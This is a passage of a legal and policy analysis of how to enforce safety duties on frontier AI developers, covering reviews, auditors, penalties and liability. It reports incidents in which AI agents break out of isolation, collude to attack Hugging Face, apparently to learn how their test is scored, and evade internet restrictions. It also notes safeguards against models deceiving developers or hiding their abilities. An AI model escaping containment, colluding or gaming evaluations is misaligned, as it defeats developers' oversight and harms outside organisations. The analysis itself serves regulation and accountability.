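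If the length of the tasks a model can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. A developer might write its strategy for a model that can do tasks that take a person one hour. By the first yearly review, it would have a model that could do eight-hour tasks. After three years, the tasks would take a person 512 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR put it at 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with about seven months for the whole period since 2019.

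| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 times | 17 times | about 5,000 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 512 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 35 times |

METR has since corrected its method, which cut the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level the best models have already reached. So the recent trend is uncertain, and nobody knows whether it will last another three years.

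Task length also doesn't measure risk, which depends on what the task is, who can ask for it and which safeguards are in place. A model that can spend a week reconciling accounts may be harmless, while one that gives good advice on making a pathogen is dangerous even if the advice takes ten minutes. The arithmetic shows only that a strategy's assumptions about what models can do may be badly out of date within a year, even on the slowest of the three estimates.

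The rules can also fall behind AI progress between updates. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended updating it regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would increase 64-fold in two years.

Monthly reviews would keep the strategy more current, but they would often take time from the people who run the safety tests. Reviewing every six months is probably enough if there is a good set of triggers for earlier reviews.

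### The Hugging Face breach as a test

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. In August METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

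OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios reported that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules. But on 20 September, an agent in another training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models.

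Existing law might not have required OpenAI even to report the July attack. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. They also count a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI and a regulator could argue at length about whether the agents' messages met that description. The U.S. House bill drops the injury requirement, so OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had lost control of a model.

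Paragraph (7)(c) would have required a review and written findings by 3 August at the latest, 14 days after OpenAI made the connection. The regulator could have argued that OpenAI should have made the connection sooner, since the victim had gone public four days earlier. OpenAI would have had to explain which part of its strategy had failed and what it had changed. The regulator could then have used the findings to ask other developers whether their agents could do the same.

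The duty might not have produced a longer pause or prevented the September incident. OpenAI stopped work without being legally required to, and its first set of fixes still wasn't enough. The duty would help more with a developer that preferred to keep training. If the developer's strategy named such a breach as a stopping condition, continuing to train would violate the duty, and the developer would have to show that it had met its own conditions before resuming.

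### May a review weaken the strategy?

A review can remove safeguards as well as update them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

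According to Semafor's headline, the company's motive was to avoid slowing development. The exception for close competition can also be defended on safety grounds. If Anthropic stops while an equally advanced rival continues, the rival will still build the dangerous model a few weeks later, and it may be less careful. A pledge to stop regardless of competitors could then badly hurt the company without protecting anyone.

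Critics reply, with good reason, that every developer can make the same argument about every other developer, so none of them ever has to stop. A promise to stop also matters most under competition, because a company with a comfortable lead could easily pause without one. Transformer called the change "The end of voluntary pauses". ARI objects to the whole system, in which developers can revise their own commitments whenever they like.

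SB 53 had been in force for less than two months. Its 30-day rule applied to the extent that the policy was part of Anthropic's framework under that law, but nobody had the power to reject the company's justification.

A legislature could go further and ban any change that weakens a strategy. This would stop developers from lowering their standards together, each using the others as justification. ARI's rule against lowering the government's minimum standards is similar.

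However, a ban on weakening each developer's own strategy would punish the companies that had promised most and give others even more reason to promise little. It can also be hard to tell whether a change makes a strategy weaker. Suppose A replaces its 50 practice networks with 50 harder ones and raises its limit from 10 break-ins to 12. The new rule may well be stricter, even though the limit is higher.

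A duty to publish reasons avoids both problems and adds little burden. Employees, journalists and competitors can compare versions of the strategy, and the company's explanation is on record if something later goes wrong. But the duty does not constrain a developer that is willing to be criticised.

A better rule would let a developer strengthen its strategy at once but require it to send the regulator its reasons 60 days before making any change that might reduce protection. The regulator could block the change if the new strategy would no longer amount to reasonable care. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have argued that an unconditional pause was pointless, but it would have had to persuade the regulator. The regulator could also have asked Anthropic's rivals for matching commitments, which would have removed much of the reason for the change.

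### Who checks

The regulator needs someone to check whether the developer did what it reported. Laws and proposals offer several candidates, who differ mainly in whom they depend on for work.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's board | Usually the shareholders | The company |
| An auditor, as in Illinois | The developer | The developer |
| A licensed verifier, as in the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from firms the government has licensed | The developer |
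| An industry body | The developers together | The developers together |
| A government examiner | The government | The government, perhaps through a levy on developers |

The board has the best access because it can demand any document and call any employee to a meeting. It should approve the strategy and every major revision, but it also answers to shareholders who want the product on the market.

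Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

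The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but an auditor who writes a harsh report this year may still not be hired next year. The audit also checks compliance, so it could confirm that A ran its one-afternoon hacking test as promised.

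The FRONTIER Act would require a similar compliance audit. Separately, a licensed verifier would judge the largest developers' safeguards and report at least every six months. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, the verifier would have seven days to issue another report. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw it. The verifier would also have to disclose any material limits on what the developer let it see.

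A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. It could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer ignored. This gives it a strong reason to document the problems it finds. But the bill would protect it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

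Some protection from liability may be necessary, since a small firm could not insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners are doing the same work, but thinks it should shrink once the public depends on the private firms. It warns against a thriving industry of verifiers who face no consequences for their own negligence.

Other proposals make private checking voluntary and reward developers for accepting it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball suggested letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, a bill from the same year, had a similar design. The reward might attract companies that would otherwise fight regulation. But if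 there were several bodies, a developer could choose the most lenient. A hospital patient might also lose her right to sue because the private certifier had made a mistake. ARI would not give developers immunity for passing an examination.

An industry body could pool the developers' knowledge, and it would probably hear about new attacks before any government did. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for legal certainty so that developers can share evaluation methods and lessons from incidents, and an industry body could organise that sharing. But the body would be a poor judge of its own members, because each developer would hesitate to condemn a practice it also used, or would be eager to condemn one that only its rival used.

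Government examiners do not depend on the developer for income. ARI wants government staff to do all the examinations at first, partly through a permanent team like the one the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest American banks. If private verifiers later took on some compliance work, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer, rotate the examiners, and eventually have the government choose one of the two verifiers for each type of risk. These rules are sensible, and a legislature could apply most of them to Illinois's auditors now.

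OpenAI also wants government testing, but its proposal would give the tester less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it also means Congress could cancel the check by underfunding CAISI.

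### Whether there are enough assessors

Didech, an Illinois lawmaker, said in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the audits that SB 315 requires. ARI believes no healthy market for verifiers exists today and is unsure one will ever emerge. OpenAI also thinks the government has to build the supply of verifiers, and proposes public grants for new assessment organisations.

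Didech and ARI may both be right, because they are talking about different work. An accounting firm with a few technical specialists can check whether A ran the tests in its strategy and whether the right person signed the results. Far fewer people can tell whether A's test for biological weapons would detect a dangerous model.

Legislators have generally responded to the shortage by delaying audit requirements. An earlier version of SB 53 would not have required yearly audits until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not require audits. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verifier within a year after the government licenses the first one able to take on a client, so the requirement would never take effect if no suitable firm applied. The bill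 would also require a yearly report to Congress on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers.

Governments are short of staff too. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the European AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also urged it to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which hires quickly and pays technical staff far more than governments usually do.

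The work is at least limited. If ten developers were each examined on ARI's five types of risk, once by the government and once by a private firm, each cycle would require 100 examinations. A government that could not manage its 50 could still start with the most dangerous models. It should use its scarce experts to judge whether strategies are adequate, and let auditors chosen by the regulator and paid by the developers check whether the companies follow their strategies.

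## Civil penalties and how a breach would be proved

Developer A has promised to suspend public access to its model if testers get past the model's refusals in more than 2 of 100 attempts. Suppose they get past in 5 of 100, and A keeps selling the model for another 30 days while its engineers work on a fix. Nobody is hurt. Under the trustee-style duty, A would still owe a penalty, but only if somebody discovered the breach, brought a case and proved it.

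### Who sues, and with what evidence

In California, New York and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the frontier AI laws. The Illinois law gives individuals no right to sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the European Union, the Commission can fine a developer directly, and the developer can challenge the fine in court. A specialist AI regulator would probably bring better cases than an attorney general's office, because the claimant needs people who can read test logs.

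The regulator also has to obtain the log. In October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents involving its models (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that it had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

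A trustee-style statute should make withholding records a breach in itself, as the EU AI Act does. It should also let the court presume that a required test never took place if the developer can't produce a record of it.

In a civil penalty case, the regulator has to show that the breach more likely than not happened, whereas a prosecutor in a criminal case has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Australian courts apply this civil standard under section 140 of the Evidence Act 1995, which also requires them to consider how serious the allegation is. In practice, a judge will want stronger evidence to find that a company hid a dangerous test result than to find that it missed a deadline.

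| Breach | What the regulator must show | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| No strategy | The duty applied to the developer, and it had no written strategy on a given date | The company was below the threshold |
| Inadequate strategy | A reasonably careful developer would have used a better safeguard, given what it knew or should have known | Other developers did the same, or the safeguard would not have worked |
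| Strategy not followed | The strategy required something in these circumstances, and the developer did not do it | The strategy means something else, or the condition was never met |
| Strategy not reviewed | A date passed, or an event happened that the developer knew or should have known about | It did hold a review, or nobody could have noticed the event |

A's breach should be fairly easy to prove. The strategy includes a limit, the test log shows a result above it, and the sales records show that the model stayed available. Proving that the strategy itself was inadequate is much harder because the regulator has to persuade a judge that A should have promised something different.

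### The case APRA lost

*APRA v Kelaher* shows how badly a case about a broad duty can go. In December 2018 APRA, the pension regulator, sued two companies in the financial group IOOF and five of the group's officers, including its managing director, Chris Kelaher, and its chairman. APRA alleged that the companies had used reserve funds to make up for investment losses and had put other interests ahead of their members'. It relied on the covenants to act with care, to serve beneficiaries' best interests and to manage conflicts.

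The alleged conduct happened before breaches of these covenants carried civil penalties, so APRA sought declarations that the defendants had broken the law and orders disqualifying the five individuals. Justice Jayne Jagot dismissed the whole case in September 2019. The headnote of *Australian Prudential Regulation Authority v Kelaher [2019] FCA 1521* (2019) gives the reason as "inadequate proof of contraventions", and APRA had to pay the defendants' costs.

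APRA had called no witnesses. It relied entirely on documents, especially reports to APRA in which IOOF had described its own conduct, according to CommBar Matters' *APRA does not appeal IOOF judgment; may seek regulatory or legislative changes*. APRA treated some of these descriptions as admissions. Jagot did not accept that a company's admission of a legal conclusion could be effective, and would not have trusted such an admission anyway. The New Daily's *Judge turfs APRA's 'unreliable' case against IOOF out of court* (2019) reports that she also criticised APRA for relying on hindsight.

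Hilder and Standen (2019), in *Not proven, but not necessarily an endorsement either*, caution against treating the result as approval of what IOOF did. That seems fair, since a regulator can lose a good case by presenting it badly. APRA decided not to appeal, although it noted that the case raised questions about conflicts and reserves that no court had tested before (APRA 2019).

An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These statements help show what the agents did, but they do not prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. To prove that, a regulator would need testimony from engineers who can explain what a competent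 developer would have done in the weeks before the attack.

ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, won a case about a much narrower duty. Australian pension law requires trustees to have a procedure for finding members with more than one account, to carry it out every year, and to merge the accounts when that is in the member's best interests. AustralianSuper, the country's largest fund, failed to do this properly for about a decade, so roughly 90,000 members paid duplicate fees and insurance premiums. It admitted the failure, and in February 2025 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$27 million.

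The admission makes the two cases hard to compare directly, but a failure to merge accounts is also easier to admit or prove than a failure to put members' interests first. A regulator enforcing the trustee-style duty should start with breaches like A's, where it can compare a specific promise with a record. Its first adequacy case should be against a strategy that almost any expert would call careless.

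### Judging the decision as it looked at the time

Suppose criminals use A's model to attack a hospital, getting past its refusals by asking for the attack in small, harmless-looking pieces. A's testers may have had 200 possible tricks to try and no particular reason to choose that one, but after the attack it will seem obvious that A should have tested for it.

The court should therefore ask what A knew or could have found out before the attack. The reasons recorded in the strategy and the findings A sent to the regulator after each review would help answer this. The court could also ask the expert witnesses to write their first report from the pre-attack documents alone, before they see how the criminals carried out the attack.

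Bonta's lawsuit illustrates the difference between good and bad evidence of foreseeability. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. Such a culture is easy to find after an accident. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already left their test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If he can prove that, hindsight is much less of a problem, because the signs were there before the attack.

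Pusateri replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. That reply could help OpenAI if a court judges care by what other developers do, but it could also hurt the company by showing that the problem was widely known and therefore foreseeable.

A regulator can avoid most of the hindsight problem by bringing cases like the one over A's 30 days of sales, where there is no disaster to distort anyone's judgment.

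### GPT-5.3-Codex and a developer's own words

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework. The allegation was potentially the first test of whether the state could hold a developer to the framework it had written.

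OpenAI's framework ranks dangerous abilities by level. In the report it published with the model, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. It lacked definite evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. It also described safeguards against people misusing the model. The complaint was about a different kind of safeguard, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that the "High" rating required these safeguards too, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

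OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the report published with the model. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. It was confident that it had complied with the law.

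Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that the company could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of independent work. Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No ruling, penalty or settlement over the complaint appears to have become public since.

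The case leaves open who was right, but it shows where a prosecution could fail. A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but when a law imposes penalties, they tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favor. If they did that here, a developer could protect itself by writing vaguely. The statute should require courts to read a strategy as a reasonable outsider would have read it when the developer adopted it, and to choose the more protective meaning if there are two.

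The timing of OpenAI's clarification is also a problem, because a developer that explains its rule on the day it relies on the explanation gives nobody a chance to object. Under the 60-day notice rule for changes that might reduce protection, a developer could still clarify its strategy but would have to do so two months before the launch.

Even with clear wording, a regulator might be unable to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI itself says it has no definitive way to measure this. The wording of the promise therefore decides who benefits from the uncertainty. Compare these two versions:

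> We will add the safeguards if the model has long-range autonomy.

> We will add the safeguards unless our tests show that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

If nobody can measure autonomy, the regulator loses under the first version, but the developer has to add the safeguards under the second. A regulator reviewing strategies should insist on the second version wherever the tests are weak.

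### The maximum penalties

If OpenAI had lost, SB 53 would have allowed a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

| Law | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | From 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
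| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | From August 2026 |

New York's legislature originally approved penalties ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes a bill that would penalise developers for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, skipping the yearly audit and failing to follow their own frameworks. The bill exempts misleading statements made in good faith. To fine a developer under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission has to find that it acted intentionally or negligently.

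Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI lists California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its front, not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support an unfair competition claim, because unfair competition law covers unlawful practices. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as separate violations by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers as a violation, the total could reach $5 billion.

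The definition of a violation can therefore matter far more than the penalty for each one. Developer A sold its model for 30 days after it should have stopped, which could count as one violation of SB 53 or as 30. A statute should settle this, preferably by treating each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation.

### When it pays to break the duty

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

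*p × F > G,*

where *p* is the chance that the company will have to pay, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose A makes an extra $100 million in profit by selling its model for those 30 days. Its lawyers estimate a 30 per cent chance that the regulator finds out, a 50 per cent chance that it then sues, and a 60 per cent chance that it wins. Multiplying these gives *p* = 9 per cent.

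The size of *F* depends on the law. In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year. At that rate, $1 million is about 11 minutes of revenue. A penalty of 3 per cent would be $1.41 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. If A is as large as Anthropic, and each law treats its conduct as a single violation, the calculation looks like this:

| Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at 9 per cent | Chance of paying needed to outweigh $100 million |
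|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $90,000 | Not even certainty is enough |
| $3 million | $270,000 | Not even certainty is enough |
| $30 million | $2.7 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| $1.41 billion | $127 million | About 7 per cent |

The American penalties are too small to deter this breach even if the regulator catches A every time. The European penalty is barely large enough. If the regulator's chance of winning falls from 60 to 40 per cent, *p* falls to 6 per cent and the expected penalty to $85 million, so A profits from the breach again. A loss like APRA's therefore weakens the law's deterrent effect on other companies, because their lawyers will give the regulator a lower chance of winning.

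The chance of discovery may also be much lower than 30 per cent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At a 5 per cent chance of discovery, *p* would be only 1.5 per cent, and the penalty would have to exceed $6.7 billion. An examiner who raised the chance of discovery to 30 per cent would deter as much as a sixfold increase in the penalty, and would probably meet less political resistance.

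Turnover-based penalties also have weaknesses. Article 101 uses turnover in the previous financial year, which can be far below a fast-growing company's current rate. A developer that earned $10 billion last year and is now earning at an annual rate of $47 billion would face a maximum of $300 million, or less than two and a half days of current revenue. Courts and regulators also rarely impose the maximum for a first breach. If the Commission fined A a tenth of the $1.41 billion, the chance of paying would have to be above 70 per cent to deter the breach.

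Legislators sometimes set the maximum penalty at a multiple of the gain. A penalty of three times the gain deters only if the chance of paying it is above one in three. If that chance is 9 per cent, the penalty would have to be more than 11 times the gain.

Real companies also care about things the formula leaves out. If A were publicly found to have ignored its own stopping condition, it could lose hospital and government customers worth more than any of the American penalties. Its chief executive might simply not want to break the law. However, very large penalties for breaking a promise would encourage developers to promise less and to keep incidents quiet. The statute could reduce this problem by reserving the largest penalties for dangerous breaches and halving them for developers that report themselves promptly.

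### A right to cure

Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would let an attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations, but would give the developer a "right to cure", meaning 30 days to fix the violation first.

This is sensible for paperwork. If a company forgets to publish an updated strategy, publishing it late gives the public what it needs, and a lawsuit would mostly waste money. This approach also suits a new law whose requirements nobody has interpreted yet.

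For A, though, a right to cure would remove nearly all the deterrent. A could go on selling until the regulator noticed, fix the refusals within 30 days, pay nothing and keep the $100 million. Some breaches can't be cured, such as publishing the weights of a model that failed its tests. The right to cure should therefore cover only missing or defective documents, and a developer should lose it after repeating the same failure.

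### Orders to stop

A court can also order a company to stop what it is doing. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, as well as pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Four days earlier, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a group of non-profits had asked the same court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are not seeking penalties.

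An order to stop can be much more expensive than a fine. If a company earns a quarter of its $47 billion annual revenue from one model, suspending that model for 30 days would cost it about $970 million in revenue, almost a thousand times the maximum SB 53 penalty. The order also reduces the danger immediately, while the company might not pay a fine until after years of appeals.

A mistaken order would do just as much harm, both to the developer and to others, such as hospitals that may be using the same model to protect their own systems. The regulator should have to show that a breach is likely and that it creates a serious danger, and the court should hear the developer's side within days. An order could often be narrower than a full suspension. In A's case, it might let hospital security teams keep access while A repaired the public version.

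According to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have let the attorney general ask a court to block the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A trustee-style statute should include a similar power, and for open-weight models the regulator has to be able to use it before the developer publishes the weights.

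### Making individuals pay

In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The state alleges that they concealed ChatGPT's risks from the public (Fortune, 2026) and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

A personal penalty may deter a director even if the same penalty would not deter the company, since a sum that a frontier developer earns in a few minutes can be a lot of money for one person. But its effect also depends on the chance of having to pay. A director with a 9 per cent chance of paying a $500,000 penalty has an expected cost of $45,000, which could be far less than her bonus for launching on time. If the company or its insurer can pay for her, her cost is close to zero, so the statute would have to forbid that. Disqualification from running a company is probably a better deterrent, because nobody can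 serve it on her behalf.

*Kelaher* also shows how hard these cases are to win, since APRA failed to disqualify any of the five individuals. Jones Day (2019), the law firm that represented IOOF's chairman, concluded that directors have an oversight role and can still rely on management when appropriate. A director of A could use this defence if the managers had told her the tests went well, but not plausibly if the board's minutes showed that she had read the result of 5 in 100 and voted to continue.

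Anthropic's 2025 proposal would require each company to name an officer responsible for following its framework. This would help a regulator establish who had received a warning. But it might lead people to avoid writing warnings down, so a statute that penalises individuals should also penalise them for destroying records or deliberately not keeping them.

### Strict liability instead

A legislature could make developers pay for the harm their models cause, however careful they were. This rule, called strict liability, would avoid much of the argument over whether a developer took enough care. Many legal systems already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

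The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) contains a model bill that would let victims of a catastrophe sue AI developers without proving negligence or a defect. The bill would apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Developers could not argue in their defence that the model had acted on its own.

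The main attraction of making developers pay for every disaster is that nobody outside the company has to know which safeguards are best. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent disasters, using knowledge the regulator does not have. Judges would not have to decide what was reasonable two years earlier, so hindsight would matter much less.

A victim has to prove far more under ordinary negligence law. She must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it fell below the required standard, and that this caused her a foreseeable loss. A group backed by the UK's Ministry of Justice has considered how English courts would apply these rules to AI. According to a summary on Mondaq, the group thought developers of general-purpose models would be unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses. It also thought a developer could be held responsible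 for creating a "source of danger", but that this would be rare.

Strict liability still requires proof of causation. The hospital patient would have to show that the attackers used A's model, and the attack would have to be large enough to count as a catastrophe. Under the trustee-style duty, the regulator does not need to prove either.

A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose A is worth $100 billion, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that its model causes $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance, preventing $5 billion of expected damage a year, so A ought to buy it. But A can lose at most $100 billion, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $500 million a year. If A cared only about its own money, it would not spend the $2 billion, even under strict liability. Compulsory insurance would help, but no insurer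 is likely to cover a loss of $1 trillion.

The strongest reason to keep the trustee-style duty for the worst risks is that it can require safeguards before any harm occurs, and the regulator can bring a case while the company still has the money to pay. Strict liability works better for serious harms that the developer can afford to pay for, because it compensates victims and rewards precautions that no regulator has thought of. The two are compatible, and the institute's bill would leave existing claims and regulators' powers in place. Records that a developer had to keep for its safety strategy could also help a victim prove that the developer's model was involved.

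## How the duty compares with principles and with detailed rules

A regulator can much more easily prove that Developer A broke its own limit of 2 in 100 than that A was careless. Legal theorists would call the limit a rule and the duty to take care a standard. *From Principles to Rules* contrasts a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, which is a rule, with "drive at a reasonable speed," which leaves the driver to work out what is reasonable. People who write about regulation usually call a broad standard like this a principle.

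### When the law gets its content

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice, focuses on when the law's requirements are decided. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts. They decide that 70 is safe enough on a motorway, and every driver can read the sign. With a standard, a judge may have to decide after a crash whether driving at 60 in fog was reasonable. Rules usually take more work to create, while standards usually take more work to use, both for the driver choosing a speed and for the court judging it later. Since drivers can easily find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to follow it.

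Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, points out that how detailed a law is and when its content is set are separate matters. A speed limit can be the same everywhere or vary with the weather and the type of vehicle, and in both cases drivers know it in advance.

The costs depend heavily on how long a rule lasts. Suppose a regulator could write detailed security rules for ten AI developers for $20 million, or a broad principle for $2 million. Checking one developer for a year costs $500,000 under the rules and $2 million under the principle, because the lawyers first have to argue about what the principle means. With these invented figures, five years would cost:

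| | Writing | Applying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that last five years | $20 million | $25 million | $45 million |
| Rules rewritten every year | $100 million | $25 million | $125 million |
| A principle | $2 million | $100 million | $102 million |

The rules are cheaper if they last longer than about 16 months. Britain's motorway speed limit has lasted since the 1960s, but a rule about testing AI agents might not last 16 months.

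A rule can also fail even when everyone obeys it, because it may cover harmless conduct or leave out dangerous conduct, and companies can exploit the gaps. *From Principles to Rules* gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. Principles have fewer such gaps, but a cautious company may do more than a principle requires and a bold one may do less. Principles also make it harder to say who is responsible when things go wrong, because lawmakers have left part of their job to the companies.

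The company supplies most of the trustee-style duty's content after the legislature passes the law but before the company acts. A's limit of 2 in 100 then works like a rule that applies only to A. The developer does most of the thinking, which is reasonable because it has most of the knowledge. The regulator has to read ten different strategies instead of one set of rules.

### Regulating how a company plans

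A law on milk could require every dairy to heat its milk to 72°C for 15 seconds. It could instead limit the bacteria in each bottle and let the dairy decide how to stay under the limit. A management-based law would require the dairy to work out where contamination could get in, plan how to prevent it, carry out the plan and keep records.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who set out the theory of management-based regulation in a 2003 article, expect it to work best where companies vary a lot and regulators can't easily measure the results. If all dairies were alike, the regulator could find the best method and require everyone to use it. If it could cheaply test every bottle, it could set a limit on bacteria and ignore the method. When the regulator can do neither, requiring each dairy to make its own plan may be the best option.

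The trustee-style duty clearly belongs to this family, as do the strategies that Australian pension trustees must write. Developers A and B, for example, need very different precautions because only A keeps control of its weights. Severe accidents are also too rare for a regulator to judge a developer by counting them.

Coglianese has since applied the theory to AI. In a 2025 article, he and Colton Crum compare management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore as long as somebody holds the other end. The comparison also fits the trustee-style duty, because a strategy restrains a developer only if somebody checks it.

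The theory fits frontier AI less well than it fits food. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could write separate rules for each, however much they differ, much as it might attach conditions to a licence. But the regulator doesn't know enough to write good rules for even one developer. And if nobody can measure safety, the regulator will also struggle to tell whether a developer's plan is making anyone safer.

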